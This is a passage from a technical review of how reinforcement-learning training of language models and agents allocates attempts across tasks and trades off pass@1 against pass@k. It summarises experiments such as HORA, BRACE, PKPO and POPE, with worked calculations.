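The gains ranged from 3.9 to 14.5 points, but pass@5 did not change significantly, and pass@20 was almost the same before and after. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve. This matches the gap argument, in which training turns occasional successes into frequent ones. The results showed no sign of inversion up to k = 20, a large number of attempts for most agents, though the data do not rule out a small gain or loss in pass@20.

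The averages don't show how much the changes varied by task. Pass rates fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, about a quarter. Some of those drops are sampling noise, but pass rates on 164 tasks rose or fell by more than a 95% margin of error, and chance alone would produce only about 25 such changes. Another 35 tasks had no passes before or after training. Starting scores also predicted the gains poorly. Auto insurance and banking support both began at 47.9%, but banking support gained 6 points more.

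In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could act in each one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in three categories, with up to five rounds of searching.

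On questions that needed two searches in sequence, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but overtook it at around k = 4, the reverse of inversion. At k = 64, the trained agent had solved 81 questions and the original had solved 77. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the original lacked, however many attempts it was given.

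The numbers are too small to support that. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not, and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the agent gained three and lost three. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that an agent can't solve it. The comparison with SFT on the same 200 questions gives stronger evidence. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine two-search questions that the SFT agent missed, and missed only one that the SFT agent solved. Unlike in Yang's mathematics experiment, the agent also solved fewer questions after SFT than before it.

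The limit on searches also affects the gap. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to look up the director and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't take the second step, no matter how many attempts it gets. A developer who measured pass@k under that limit could dismiss a task that the agent could solve with a second search. In this experiment, both the original and the trained agent stopped benefiting from more searches after two rounds, so the trained agent's small lead came from making better use of the same number of searches.

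## Rules for giving hard tasks more attempts

GRPO normally gives every task in a batch the same number of attempts, even tasks whose attempts will probably all receive the same reward. An allocation rule divides the same total number of attempts unevenly among the tasks. Whether it should favour hard tasks depends on what the extra attempts are for, how many there are, and how well the developer knows each task's success probability.

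### What one more attempt is worth

Suppose the developer knows p for every task and wants as many tasks as possible to have at least one pass. If a task already has m attempts, one more raises its chance of a pass by

p(1 − p)^m

because the extra attempt makes a difference only if it passes and the other m all fail. In percentage points, this gives:

| Success probability p | 1st attempt | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 50th |
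|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A first attempt adds the most to the chance of solving a task at least once when the task is the easiest one. After m attempts at each task, the next attempt adds the most where p, the success rate of a single attempt, is 1/(m + 1). A tenth attempt therefore helps most on a task that the model solves one time in ten.

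The best division of attempts therefore depends on the budget. If each attempt goes to the task with the largest remaining gain, a budget of ten gives these four tasks 2, 3, 5 and 0 attempts, from easiest to hardest. A budget of 100 gives them 3, 7, 28 and 62, so the hardest task goes from no attempts to the largest share.

This calculation fixes the split of attempts across tasks in advance, which suits training systems that run many attempts in parallel. A developer who could see each result before choosing the next attempt would stop attempting each task once an attempt succeeded.

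### When the success probability is unknown

Developers have to estimate a task's success probability p from a few attempts, so choosing tasks with low observed pass rates also selects some easier tasks that failed by chance. A task with p = 0.5 fails five times in a row 3% of the time. If a pool has 900 such tasks and 100 with p = 0.02, and the developer picks every task that fails all five attempts, the selection will contain about 90 of the tasks with p = 0.02 and 28 of those with p = 0.5. Nearly a quarter of the selected tasks will be there by chance.

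If the same agent tried the selected tasks again, its pass rate would rise from 0 to about 13% without any training. A developer who trained on the tasks before retrying them could mistake this rise for an effect of training. Fresh attempts before training would give a fair baseline.

Using the observed pass rate as p causes the opposite mistake. If a task has no passes, its estimated p is 0, so the formula values every further attempt at 0, and the task gets no more attempts while attempts at any other task have positive value. A rule must therefore allow for p being small but not zero. It must also account for p changing as the model trains, which makes old results stale, while new test attempts use up part of the budget.

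### Hit-Utility Optimal Rollout Allocation

In *Where to Spend Rollouts*, Wang and colleagues handle both problems with a rule called Hit-Utility Optimal Rollout Allocation (HORA). It uses part of each training step's budget for pilot attempts, then assigns the rest based on the results. In their main experiments, each task gets eight pilot attempts, and HORA then assigns an average of 24 more per task.

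1. The model makes eight attempts at every task, and the grader counts the passes, c.
2. The uniform prior described earlier turns this count into a distribution for p with mean (c + 1)/10.
3. HORA calculates a "hit utility" for each task, which is the chance that its extra attempts include at least one pass, averaged over that distribution. The first extra attempt adds (c + 1)/10. If j extra attempts have already been assigned, the value of the next one is multiplied by (9 − c + j)/(11 + j) to get the value of the one after it.
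4. HORA gives one attempt to the task with the highest current value, updates that value, and repeats until the budget runs out.

This greedy procedure maximizes its objective. Each task's values only fall, so taking the largest value at every step gives the largest total.

For four tasks with 0, 1, 4 and 8 passes in the pilot, the calculation gives:

| Pilot passes | Value of 1st extra attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Share of 12 extra attempts | Share of 96 |
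|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 3 | 51 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.084 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.227 | 0.114 | 0.061 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 2 | 4 |

The first extra attempt goes to the task that passed eight times in the pilot, because hit utility counts only passes among the extra attempts. Wang and colleagues defend extra attempts on this task by arguing that one may fail, which would give the group a failure to compare with its passes. That argument doesn't apply to the task with four passes, whose group already has both passes and failures, so extra attempts there only make the comparison more precise.

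#### Why unsolved tasks absorb a large budget

As the budget grows, the task with no passes gets a larger share of the extra attempts. It gets a quarter of them when there are 12 and more than half when there are 96, and it would get about three quarters if there were 1,000. Eight failures are compatible with a tiny p, whereas a single pass in the pilot is strong evidence against it. Extra attempts therefore lose value much more slowly on this task than on the others. The value of the j-th extra attempt eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/j² for a task with no passes, 1/j³ for a task with one, and 1/j⁶ for a task with four.

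HORA can give a task these extra attempts even if the task is impossible. It fixes the allocation after the pilot, so if the first 30 of the 51 extra attempts fail, the other 21 still go ahead. It also keeps no record from one training step to the next, so an impossible task would get the same large share every time it came up alongside similar tasks.

In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, tasks with no pilot passes made up 15% of the batch and received 58% of the extra attempts, while tasks with eight pilot passes made up 51% and received 12%. Tasks with no pilot passes averaged 104 extra attempts and 3.6 passes. The rule's estimate of p for such a task is 10%, which predicts about 10.4 passes. The uniform prior thus led the rule to overestimate the average pass rate of these tasks nearly threefold. Because 3.6 is an average, many of these tasks may still have had no passes.

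#### Results against equal allocation

Wang and colleagues compared HORA with GRPO at the same total number of attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Model | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 70.0% |
| Equal allocation | 70.8% | 93.4% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| HORA | 73.9% | 94.4% | 9.2% | 73.3% |

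AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gain in the last column is two problems. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single gain. Across three model sizes and four benchmarks, HORA's pass@k at the largest k was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. Pass@1 changed little for the smaller models, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it fell slightly on three of the four benchmarks.

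A simpler variant gave all the extra attempts to tasks that had no passes in the pilot. Its pass@1 was lower than HORA's on every benchmark. On AIME 2025, its pass@1024 was 56.7%, compared with 70.0% for HORA and 63.3% for equal allocation, which ignores difficulty.

HORA also needs many attempts to outperform equal allocation. When the average fell from 32 attempts per task to 16, eight of which still went to the pilot, the two methods did about equally well. Many developers of agents could not afford even the pilot. At the average list price of $48 per attempt on the long tasks described earlier, 104 extra attempts would cost about $5,000 for one task in one training step.

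### A budget ladder for computer-use agents

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes "dynamic compute budgeting" for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The method defines a series of increasing budgets, each with a success threshold, and larger budgets have lower thresholds. Each task gets the smallest budget at which its pass rate reaches the threshold.

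Their description of the rule gives no numbers, so this example uses rungs of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, with thresholds of 75%, 25% and 5%. A task that passes three of its first four attempts stops there. One that passes only once goes on to 16 attempts and needs four passes to stop. If it still falls short, it gets 64 attempts and again needs four passes.

The flight-booking agent with p = 0.25 would normally move past the first rung, but about 5% of the time it would pass three or more attempts and sampling would stop early. At 16 attempts, the chance of stopping would be about 60%. Small samples therefore misplace some tasks here too, but a task stopped too soon has at least produced several successful attempts.

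The rule is meant to collect those successes. At this stage of training, Xue and colleagues keep only the successful attempts, remove redundant steps and train the model to imitate what remains. Unlike in GRPO, a successful attempt is useful here even without a failed one to compare it with. Easy tasks still get few attempts, because another copy of a familiar solution adds little.

The formula does not specify what to do with a task that clears no rung. In the example, an impossible task would use all 64 attempts before the developer had to decide. The top rung at least limits the number of wasted attempts, which HORA's formula does not.

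The larger EvoCUA model solved 56.7% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. The whole stage of training on successful attempts added 3.1 points. Xue and colleagues do not compare the ladder with an equal allocation of attempts, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the ladder.

### Forecasting mixed groups for tool-using agents

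*Measure First, Then Allocate* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a rule that keeps every group at five attempts and chooses which tasks get a group. The agents use tools to change records in databases, and the grader checks the final state. In a log of 92,706 earlier groups, 85.2% were uniform.

BRACE tries to predict which groups will be mixed, with both successes and failures, before running them. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of five is mixed is 94% for p = 0.5, 41% for p = 0.1 and 5% for p = 0.01. It is also 41% for p = 0.9, so the rule favours tasks of medium difficulty over both hard and easy ones.

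BRACE estimates p from the log of earlier runs instead of a pilot. It counts at most 20 passes and 40 failures per task, so that old results don't outweigh new ones, and adds the current run's results as they arrive. It is more likely to select tasks with a higher forecast. It fills a further 5% or 10% of the places with tasks drawn at random, so that tasks that seem hopeless or finished are occasionally retried in case p has changed.

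The forecast also accounts for correlation between attempts in the same group. Tran and colleagues fitted a correlation of about 0.78, which cuts the chance that a group contains both successes and failures at p = 0.5 from 94% to 23%. This correction reduced the average error in predicting the share of uniform groups, where all attempts succeed or all fail, from 59 percentage points to less than 6.

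Such a high correlation would be surprising if it came only from dependence between fresh attempts, so part of it may reflect errors in p. The log combines three sizes of model at different stages of training. If one model always solves a task and another never does, the task would look half-solved in the combined record, even though all attempts within each model's own groups would have the same result.

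On 295 tasks kept out of training, BRACE beat equal sampling at every model size:

| Model size | Before training | Equal sampling | BRACE | BRACE without the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 8.6% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| 4 billion | 9.7% | 11.4% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| 8 billion | 11.4% | 13.2% | 16.5% | 12.2% |

Without the log, most of the advantage disappeared at the smallest size and all of it at the largest. One run with the 4-billion-parameter model used a log of 651,804 past attempts, about 40 times the 16,000 that a 100-step training run generates. Tran and colleagues did not collect these attempts for BRACE, and they count the compute for them separately. That is reasonable for a laboratory that already has old runs on file, but a team without them should expect results closer to the last column. Tran and colleagues also trained only once per configuration, so differences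 of a point or two between variants could be noise.

### Rules that reduce noise or abandon groups early

A rule can also aim to make each training update less noisy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose VIP, which allocates attempts to minimise the variance of the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model. For a version of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, they show that a task's contribution to this variance is proportional to

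p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of attempts. The proof assumes that whether an attempt passes is unrelated to the size of its gradient. If tasks are otherwise alike, the best n − 1 is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so half-solved tasks get the most attempts. VIP also sets a minimum and a maximum for each task.

When p is known, the split of 100 attempts among the four tasks from the start of this section depends heavily on the aim. These figures ignore VIP's limits for simplicity.

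| Aim | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| At least one pass per task | 3 | 7 | 28 | 62 |
| At least one pass and one failure | 26 | 8 | 26 | 40 |
| Lowest gradient variance | 25 | 41 | 25 | 9 |

The half-solved task produces a pass and a failure almost immediately, so it needs few attempts for either aim. But its results vary the most, so it needs many attempts for a precise average. The hardest task has low variance, but only because most of its groups contain no passes and contribute exactly zero.

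VIP predicts p before any attempts in a training step, using recent results on tasks with similar wording. In one test on AIME 2024, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an average of eight attempts per task, it raised pass@32 from 18.3% to 30.6% and the average pass rate from 3.4% to 9.7%. When used to train a model to use a search tool, it raised the share of exact answers on one set of questions from 20% to 23.2%. But with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same budget as in the AIME 2024 test, pass@32 on AIME 2025 fell from 45% to 34%.

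*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into bins by a running pass@8 for each task, then moves attempts between bins according to a similar variance argument. A separate method in the paper gives harder bins more weight in the updates. Each method improved pass@8 by about 10% (relative) over GRPO, averaged across three model sizes.

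Pass@8 is an uneven scale for this purpose because it separates hard tasks finely but groups tasks the model solves half the time with tasks it always solves. If bins are ten percentage points wide, the lowest holds only tasks with p below about 0.013, while the highest holds every task with p above about 0.25, where pass@8 reaches 90%.

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA, which saves attempts by abandoning groups whose attempts look likely to all have the same result. With a uniform prior, if the first n of eight attempts have the same result, the chance that the full group will be mixed is (8 − n)/9. SARA abandons a group when this chance falls below 0.45, which happens after four identical results. It then spends the remaining attempts on a new task.

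This saves most on tasks that the model always or never solves, but it also discards useful groups from hard tasks. At p = 0.1, 57% of full groups of eight are mixed, but only 34% are mixed within the first four attempts. At p = 0.01, the figures are 7.7% and 3.9%. SARA therefore loses about half of the mixed groups from the hardest tasks, compared with 12% from tasks solved half the time. This makes the threshold counterproductive for developers who want more successes on tasks the model rarely solves.

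### Half-solved tasks, rarely solved tasks, or neither

BRACE and VIP favor half-solved tasks because almost every group of attempts at them contains both passes and failures, so each attempt is likely to contribute to learning. HORA is designed to protect pass@k at large k, which depends on rarely solved tasks, the same tasks that ordinary training tends to lose. A third view is that developers should give few attempts to either kind of task, because half-solved tasks will probably improve anyway and tasks with very low p need a hint or partial solution before more attempts become worthwhile. At p = 0.001, the 112 attempts that HORA gave an average unsolved task would all fail 89% of the time.

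Experiments comparing these choices give different results partly because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues replaced VIP's allocation with a rule that gives more attempts to tasks with lower predicted accuracy. On AIME 2024, this rule reached a pass@32 of 24.6%, compared with 18.3% for equal allocation and 30.6% for VIP, which targets variance.

Wang and colleagues compared VIP's allocation with HORA's, using a 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. The two did about equally well up to k = 128. At k = 1,024, HORA solved 21 of the 30 problems, equal allocation 19, and VIP's allocation 18. These results give a developer who cares about k = 1 or k = 32 little reason to prefer HORA, and a three-problem lead is weak evidence even at k = 1,024. But both experiments are evidence against simply giving the most attempts to whichever problems look hardest.

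#### How the best group size changes with the budget

The most extensive evidence on the number of attempts comes from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), who used about 120,000 GPU-hours for *IsoCompute Playbook*. They gave every problem in a run the same number of attempts and varied that number between runs, so they did not test allocation rules directly. However, they trained separately on easy problems, which the main model initially solved on 30% to 60% of attempts, and hard problems, which it initially solved on at most 6.25%.

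The total number of attempts in a run is

problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

so with a fixed total, larger groups mean fewer updates or fewer problems in each. On both sets, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. On the easy set, it levelled off at 512. On the hard set, it levelled off at a lower number, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result than smaller ones.

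Smaller groups gave a better average score on the hard set, even though hard problems need more attempts to produce a pass. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on problems that still yield no signal, while smaller groups allow more updates, which improve the model on the hard problems where it already has some success. When they chose the group size by pass@4 instead, larger groups did better on the hard set because they found solutions to more problems. On the easy set, larger groups mainly improved pass^4.

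The conflict was sharpest on problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128. Larger groups raised pass@k on these problems but made success less reliable, lowering both pass^k and the average score. The model could therefore solve some of these problems with more attempts, which is a reason not to give up on every task with a long run of failures.

Larger groups also reduce the problem described earlier, in which training on some tasks makes the model worse at others. At equal compute, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly than groups of eight and left fewer hard problems with a pass rate of zero. A per-task rule that shrinks the groups for most tasks to give a few hard tasks large ones could lose some of this benefit.

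Training a model only on hard tasks can also make it much worse at easier ones it could previously solve. Cheng and colleagues found this in a separate experiment, where they trained a model only on problems it had failed 128 times. Replacing half of the training set with problems the model solved on 30% to 60% of attempts prevented most of this loss and only slightly reduced its performance on the hard problems. Adding problems it solved on 60% to 90% of attempts did not help, and sometimes made the results worse.

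## Training on pass@k and the loss of single-attempt success

A developer can favour hard tasks in training by giving them more attempts or more weight. Extra attempts don't change a task's weight if the training program averages each task's attempts before combining tasks, so a task with 56 attempts counts as much as one with eight. If the program instead averages over all 64 attempts, the first task counts seven times as much, so an allocation rule can change the weights by accident. HORA, which reallocates attempts among tasks, largely preserved pass@1 in its tests. Training on pass@k changes the weights and has lowered pass@1 in several experiments.

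### How much weight each task gets

Ordinary RLVR tries to raise the average of p over tasks, while training on pass@k tries to raise the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. If an update raises a task's p slightly, its pass@k rises by that amount multiplied by the slope of the curve:

weight = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the derivative of pass@k with respect to the single-attempt success rate is k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A better attempt adds to pass@k only when none of the others solves the task.

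With k = 8, the weight is 5.59 for a task with p = 0.05 and 0.0625 for one with p = 0.5, so the harder task gets about 89 times as much weight. Tasks with p below about 0.26 get more weight than in ordinary training, and the rest get less.

A task with p = 0 has the largest weight of all, but the model still learns nothing from it, because the weight multiplies a learning signal of zero. For a common training method, Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the update from one task as p(1 − p) times a term that depends on how its passing and failing attempts differ. Leaving that term aside, the size of the update depends on p as follows:

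| Success probability p | Weight for k = 8 | Update size, pass@1 training | Update size, pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 7.72 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 5.59 | 0.048 | 0.265 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | under 0.000001 | 0.090 | under 0.000001 |

Ordinary training makes its largest updates on tasks the model solves half the time, while pass@8 training makes them on tasks it solves one time in nine. GRPO already gives slightly more weight to hard tasks than ordinary training does, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the update size proportional to the square root of p(1 − p) rather than to p(1 − p), where p is the model's single-attempt success rate on the task.

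The small updates in the third column are the main argument for reweighting. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that easy problems produce larger gradients and so dominate ordinary training. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on hard problems was slower but gave a higher pass@128 on problems the base model could not solve.

### Pass@K Policy Optimization

Walder and Karkhanis build the weight into the rewards, so developers can use it with existing training code. Their method, Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO), uses every set of k attempts from a group of n. An attempt's reward is the share of these sets that include it and contain at least one pass. A passing attempt therefore gets k/n. A failed attempt gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 others, drawn at random from the remaining n − 1, include a pass.

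For a group of eight with k = 4, the rewards are:

| Passes in the group | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

With k = 1, a pass would earn 0.125 and a failure nothing, however many attempts passed. With k = 4, the gap between a lone pass and a failure is more than twice as large, but a task with five or more passes no longer affects the model, because every set of four contains a pass. Failures earn some reward when they belong to a set that contains a pass, so training discourages unusual approaches less.

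In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version that credits an attempt only with how much it improves on the best result among the others in its set. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that this credit is never negative, which leaves avoidable noise in the updates. Subtracting a suitable baseline cut an estimate of that noise by 77% in one model.

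Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models with 16 attempts per task and tested them on new problems. The table compares training on pass@1 with training on pass@8, averaged over three runs:

| Model and subject | pass@1 after pass@1 training | pass@1 after pass@8 training | pass@8 after pass@1 training | pass@8 after pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
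| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 76.8% |

Training on pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@8 by 3.6 to 10.5 points. Comparing the two pass@1 columns with each other, or the two pass@8 columns, is more reliable than comparing pass@1 with pass@8. After pass@1 training, Llama's code score rises by 0.07 points with a second attempt and by another 1.77 with the third and fourth. That is impossible for one model measured on one set of attempts, so the scores for different k probably come from different samples or stages of training.

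On harder tasks, pass@1 rose instead. Walder and Karkhanis also trained on the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which ask for the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles even once. With k = 8, it solved 84% of them at least once, and its pass@1 on new puzzles was 26.7%, compared with 2.0% after ordinary training. Llama's pass@1 was 29.7%, compared with 3.3%. When ordinary training finds too few passes to make progress, training on pass@k sacrifices little single-attempt success.

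Other developers had pursued pass@k through advantage shaping, which adjusts GRPO's advantages directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related, since each choice of advantages amounts to maximising some function of p. One such adjustment favours hard tasks by multiplying the GRPO update for each task by the model's failure rate on that task. This is equivalent to adding a bonus that is largest at p = 0.5, so it discourages the model from settling completely on one way of solving a task.

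### How helping hard tasks can lower pass@1

The weight is never negative, so it is not obvious why pass@k training should ever reduce pass@1. Barakat and colleagues explain it in four steps:

1. On any single task, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point in the same direction, because they differ only by the weight.
2. Pass@k gives much more weight to tasks with a low success probability.
3. All tasks share the model's parameters, so an update that improves one task can make another worse. Barakat and colleagues call this negative interference, and it occurs when the two tasks' gradients point in partly opposite directions.
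4. If the heavily weighted tasks interfere strongly enough with the rest, the average pass@k gradient points partly against the average pass@1 gradient. A small enough step along it then raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

To make this exact, they give each task an agreement score, the inner product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A positive score means that improving the task also tends to improve pass@1 overall. The inner product of the two average gradients is then

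average over tasks of (weight × agreement)

and the objectives conflict when it is negative. Suppose nine tasks have p = 0.5 and an agreement of +1, while a tenth has p = 0.05 and an agreement of −1. With equal weights, the average is +0.8. With the pass@8 weights, it is about −0.5, because the one hard task outweighs the other nine.

The weights follow from the definition of pass@k, so the argument depends on whether hard tasks interfere with the rest. Barakat and colleagues measured agreement for an 8-billion-parameter model on 86 hard and 464 easy mathematics problems. Hard problems tended to have negative scores and easy ones positive scores, and the pass@k weights turned the average score from positive to negative. But this was a deliberate stress test that left out every problem the model solved between 10% and 85% of the time, and it used gradients from only the model's final hidden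 layer.

Their training experiment is closer to normal practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, on pass@8 for 500 steps. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, drawing 2,000 training problems each time, and tested the model on 500 other problems with 32 attempts at each. The last column shows the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

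| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.49. The cosine between the gradients started near zero and then became negative, as predicted. These changes are measured against the starting model, not a copy trained on pass@1 with the same problems, so some of the fall in pass@1 could be a side effect of further training, though the negative cosine suggests that interference contributed.

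### When the objectives do not conflict

Barakat and colleagues prove that if no two tasks interfere negatively, the gradients of pass@k for any two values of k never conflict. Under the weaker condition that every task's agreement score is zero or positive, a small pass@k update will not lower pass@1. The pass@k and pass@1 gradients also point the same way if all tasks have the same p, since the tasks then have the same weight.

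A model with specialised strategies does not always have to do worse on one task to do better on another. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three tasks. Two of the strategies are specialists, each of which always solves its own task, solves the other specialist's task 90% of the time, and solves the third task half the time. The third strategy is a generalist that solves the first two tasks 96% of the time and always solves the third. If the model switches from using the first specialist 60% of the time and the second 40% to always using the generalist, its success rate stays at 96% on the first task, rises from 94% to 96% on the second, and doubles from 50% to 100% on the third.

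Evidence on how common interference is remains mixed. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found much less interference between tasks in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of passing and failing attempts and found little interference, either within a problem or across the training batch. This is only indirect evidence against widespread interference, because Barakat and colleagues' argument concerns whole tasks.

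Where hard tasks do interfere, a larger k can make the conflict worse. Barakat and colleagues prove that if every strongly interfering task has a lower p than every other task, the gradients always conflict once k is large enough. They acknowledge that real tasks may not meet this condition. The result also describes only one small update from a fixed model, and pass@1 may level off or recover as training changes p and the gradients.

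Barakat and colleagues' training run is weak evidence about agents because it covers only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one kind of mathematics problem and one value of k. Agent tasks may have more in common than mathematics problems do, since reading tool output carefully helps with almost all of them, or they may conflict more, since one customer-service policy can require what another forbids. Zhai and colleagues' search agent did not follow the usual pattern in mathematics, as its advantage over the base model appeared only at larger k. To find out whether pass@k training lowers an agent's pass@1, developers would need to train matched agents, one on pass@1 and one on pass@k, and compare them on the same tasks.

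### Smaller k, mixed objectives and checks

A smaller k makes the weights much less extreme. With k = 2, a task at p = 0.05 counts 1.9 times as much as one at p = 0.5, instead of 89 times. Takashiro and colleagues used k = 2 in their main experiments. Their models outperformed GRPO-trained ones when given a moderate or large number of attempts, but GRPO remained competitive when models had very few attempts.

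But even training with k = 2 lowers pass@1. In Walder and Karkhanis's four comparisons, it produced about half the pass@8 gain of training with k = 8, and 44% to 65% of the pass@1 loss. So a smaller k mostly reduces both the gain and the loss.

Another option is to train on a mixture of pass@1 and pass@k. With equal shares of pass@1 and pass@8, a task's weight is 3.29 at p = 0.05 and 0.53 at p = 0.5, a ratio of about six. The weight never falls below 0.5, so the model keeps learning from tasks it often solves.

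A developer can also change the objective during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k at every k above 1 than a model given ordinary training throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. This is the most direct evidence that the loss of pass@1 is avoidable, although they demonstrated it with only one simple schedule.

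Barakat and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on low-success tasks before using pass@k. They also propose capping the task weights, reducing them for interfering tasks, or blocking the part of an update that would lower pass@1. They have not tested these remedies in full training runs. Measuring agreement across the whole model could also miss conflicts within it. In joint training on mathematics and question answering, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that the overall gradients looked unrelated while individual parts of the model conflicted consistently. Tracking pass@1 separately on easy and hard tasks would at least reveal any drop in single-attempt success.

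Developers can also encourage exploration while keeping pass@1 as the objective. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does this by changing the limits on each update so that rare passing attempts keep more of their influence.

### Partial solutions for tasks the model never solves

None of these choices of weight helps when every attempt fails. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used Walder and Karkhanis's reward formula for pass@k training on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts at each. As k increased, the number of problems the model solved at least once fell, and so did its average single-attempt success rate.

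Qu and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of passes to learn from, and add that pass@k training shrinks the difference in reward between passes and failures. By the formula, the second effect depends on k. When a group has only one pass, the difference is smaller than in ordinary training only if k equals the group size, and then every attempt gets the same reward. When a group has several passes, the difference also shrinks at smaller values of k. The ARC-AGI-1 result is compatible with this failure, since the model solved those puzzles at least occasionally and so had passes to learn from.

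Their alternative, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), makes passes more likely by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution. For each problem, they try openings of different lengths and choose the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. They then train on equal numbers of versions of the hard problems with and without the opening. The model learns only from its own continuations, not by imitating the opening.

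The next table shows results on the hard training problems without guidance, and on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
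| The same, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| The same, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Guidance raised pass@1 and pass@16 on the hard problems in all three mixtures, without lowering pass@1 on AIME. Imitating complete human solutions did much worse, with pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME.

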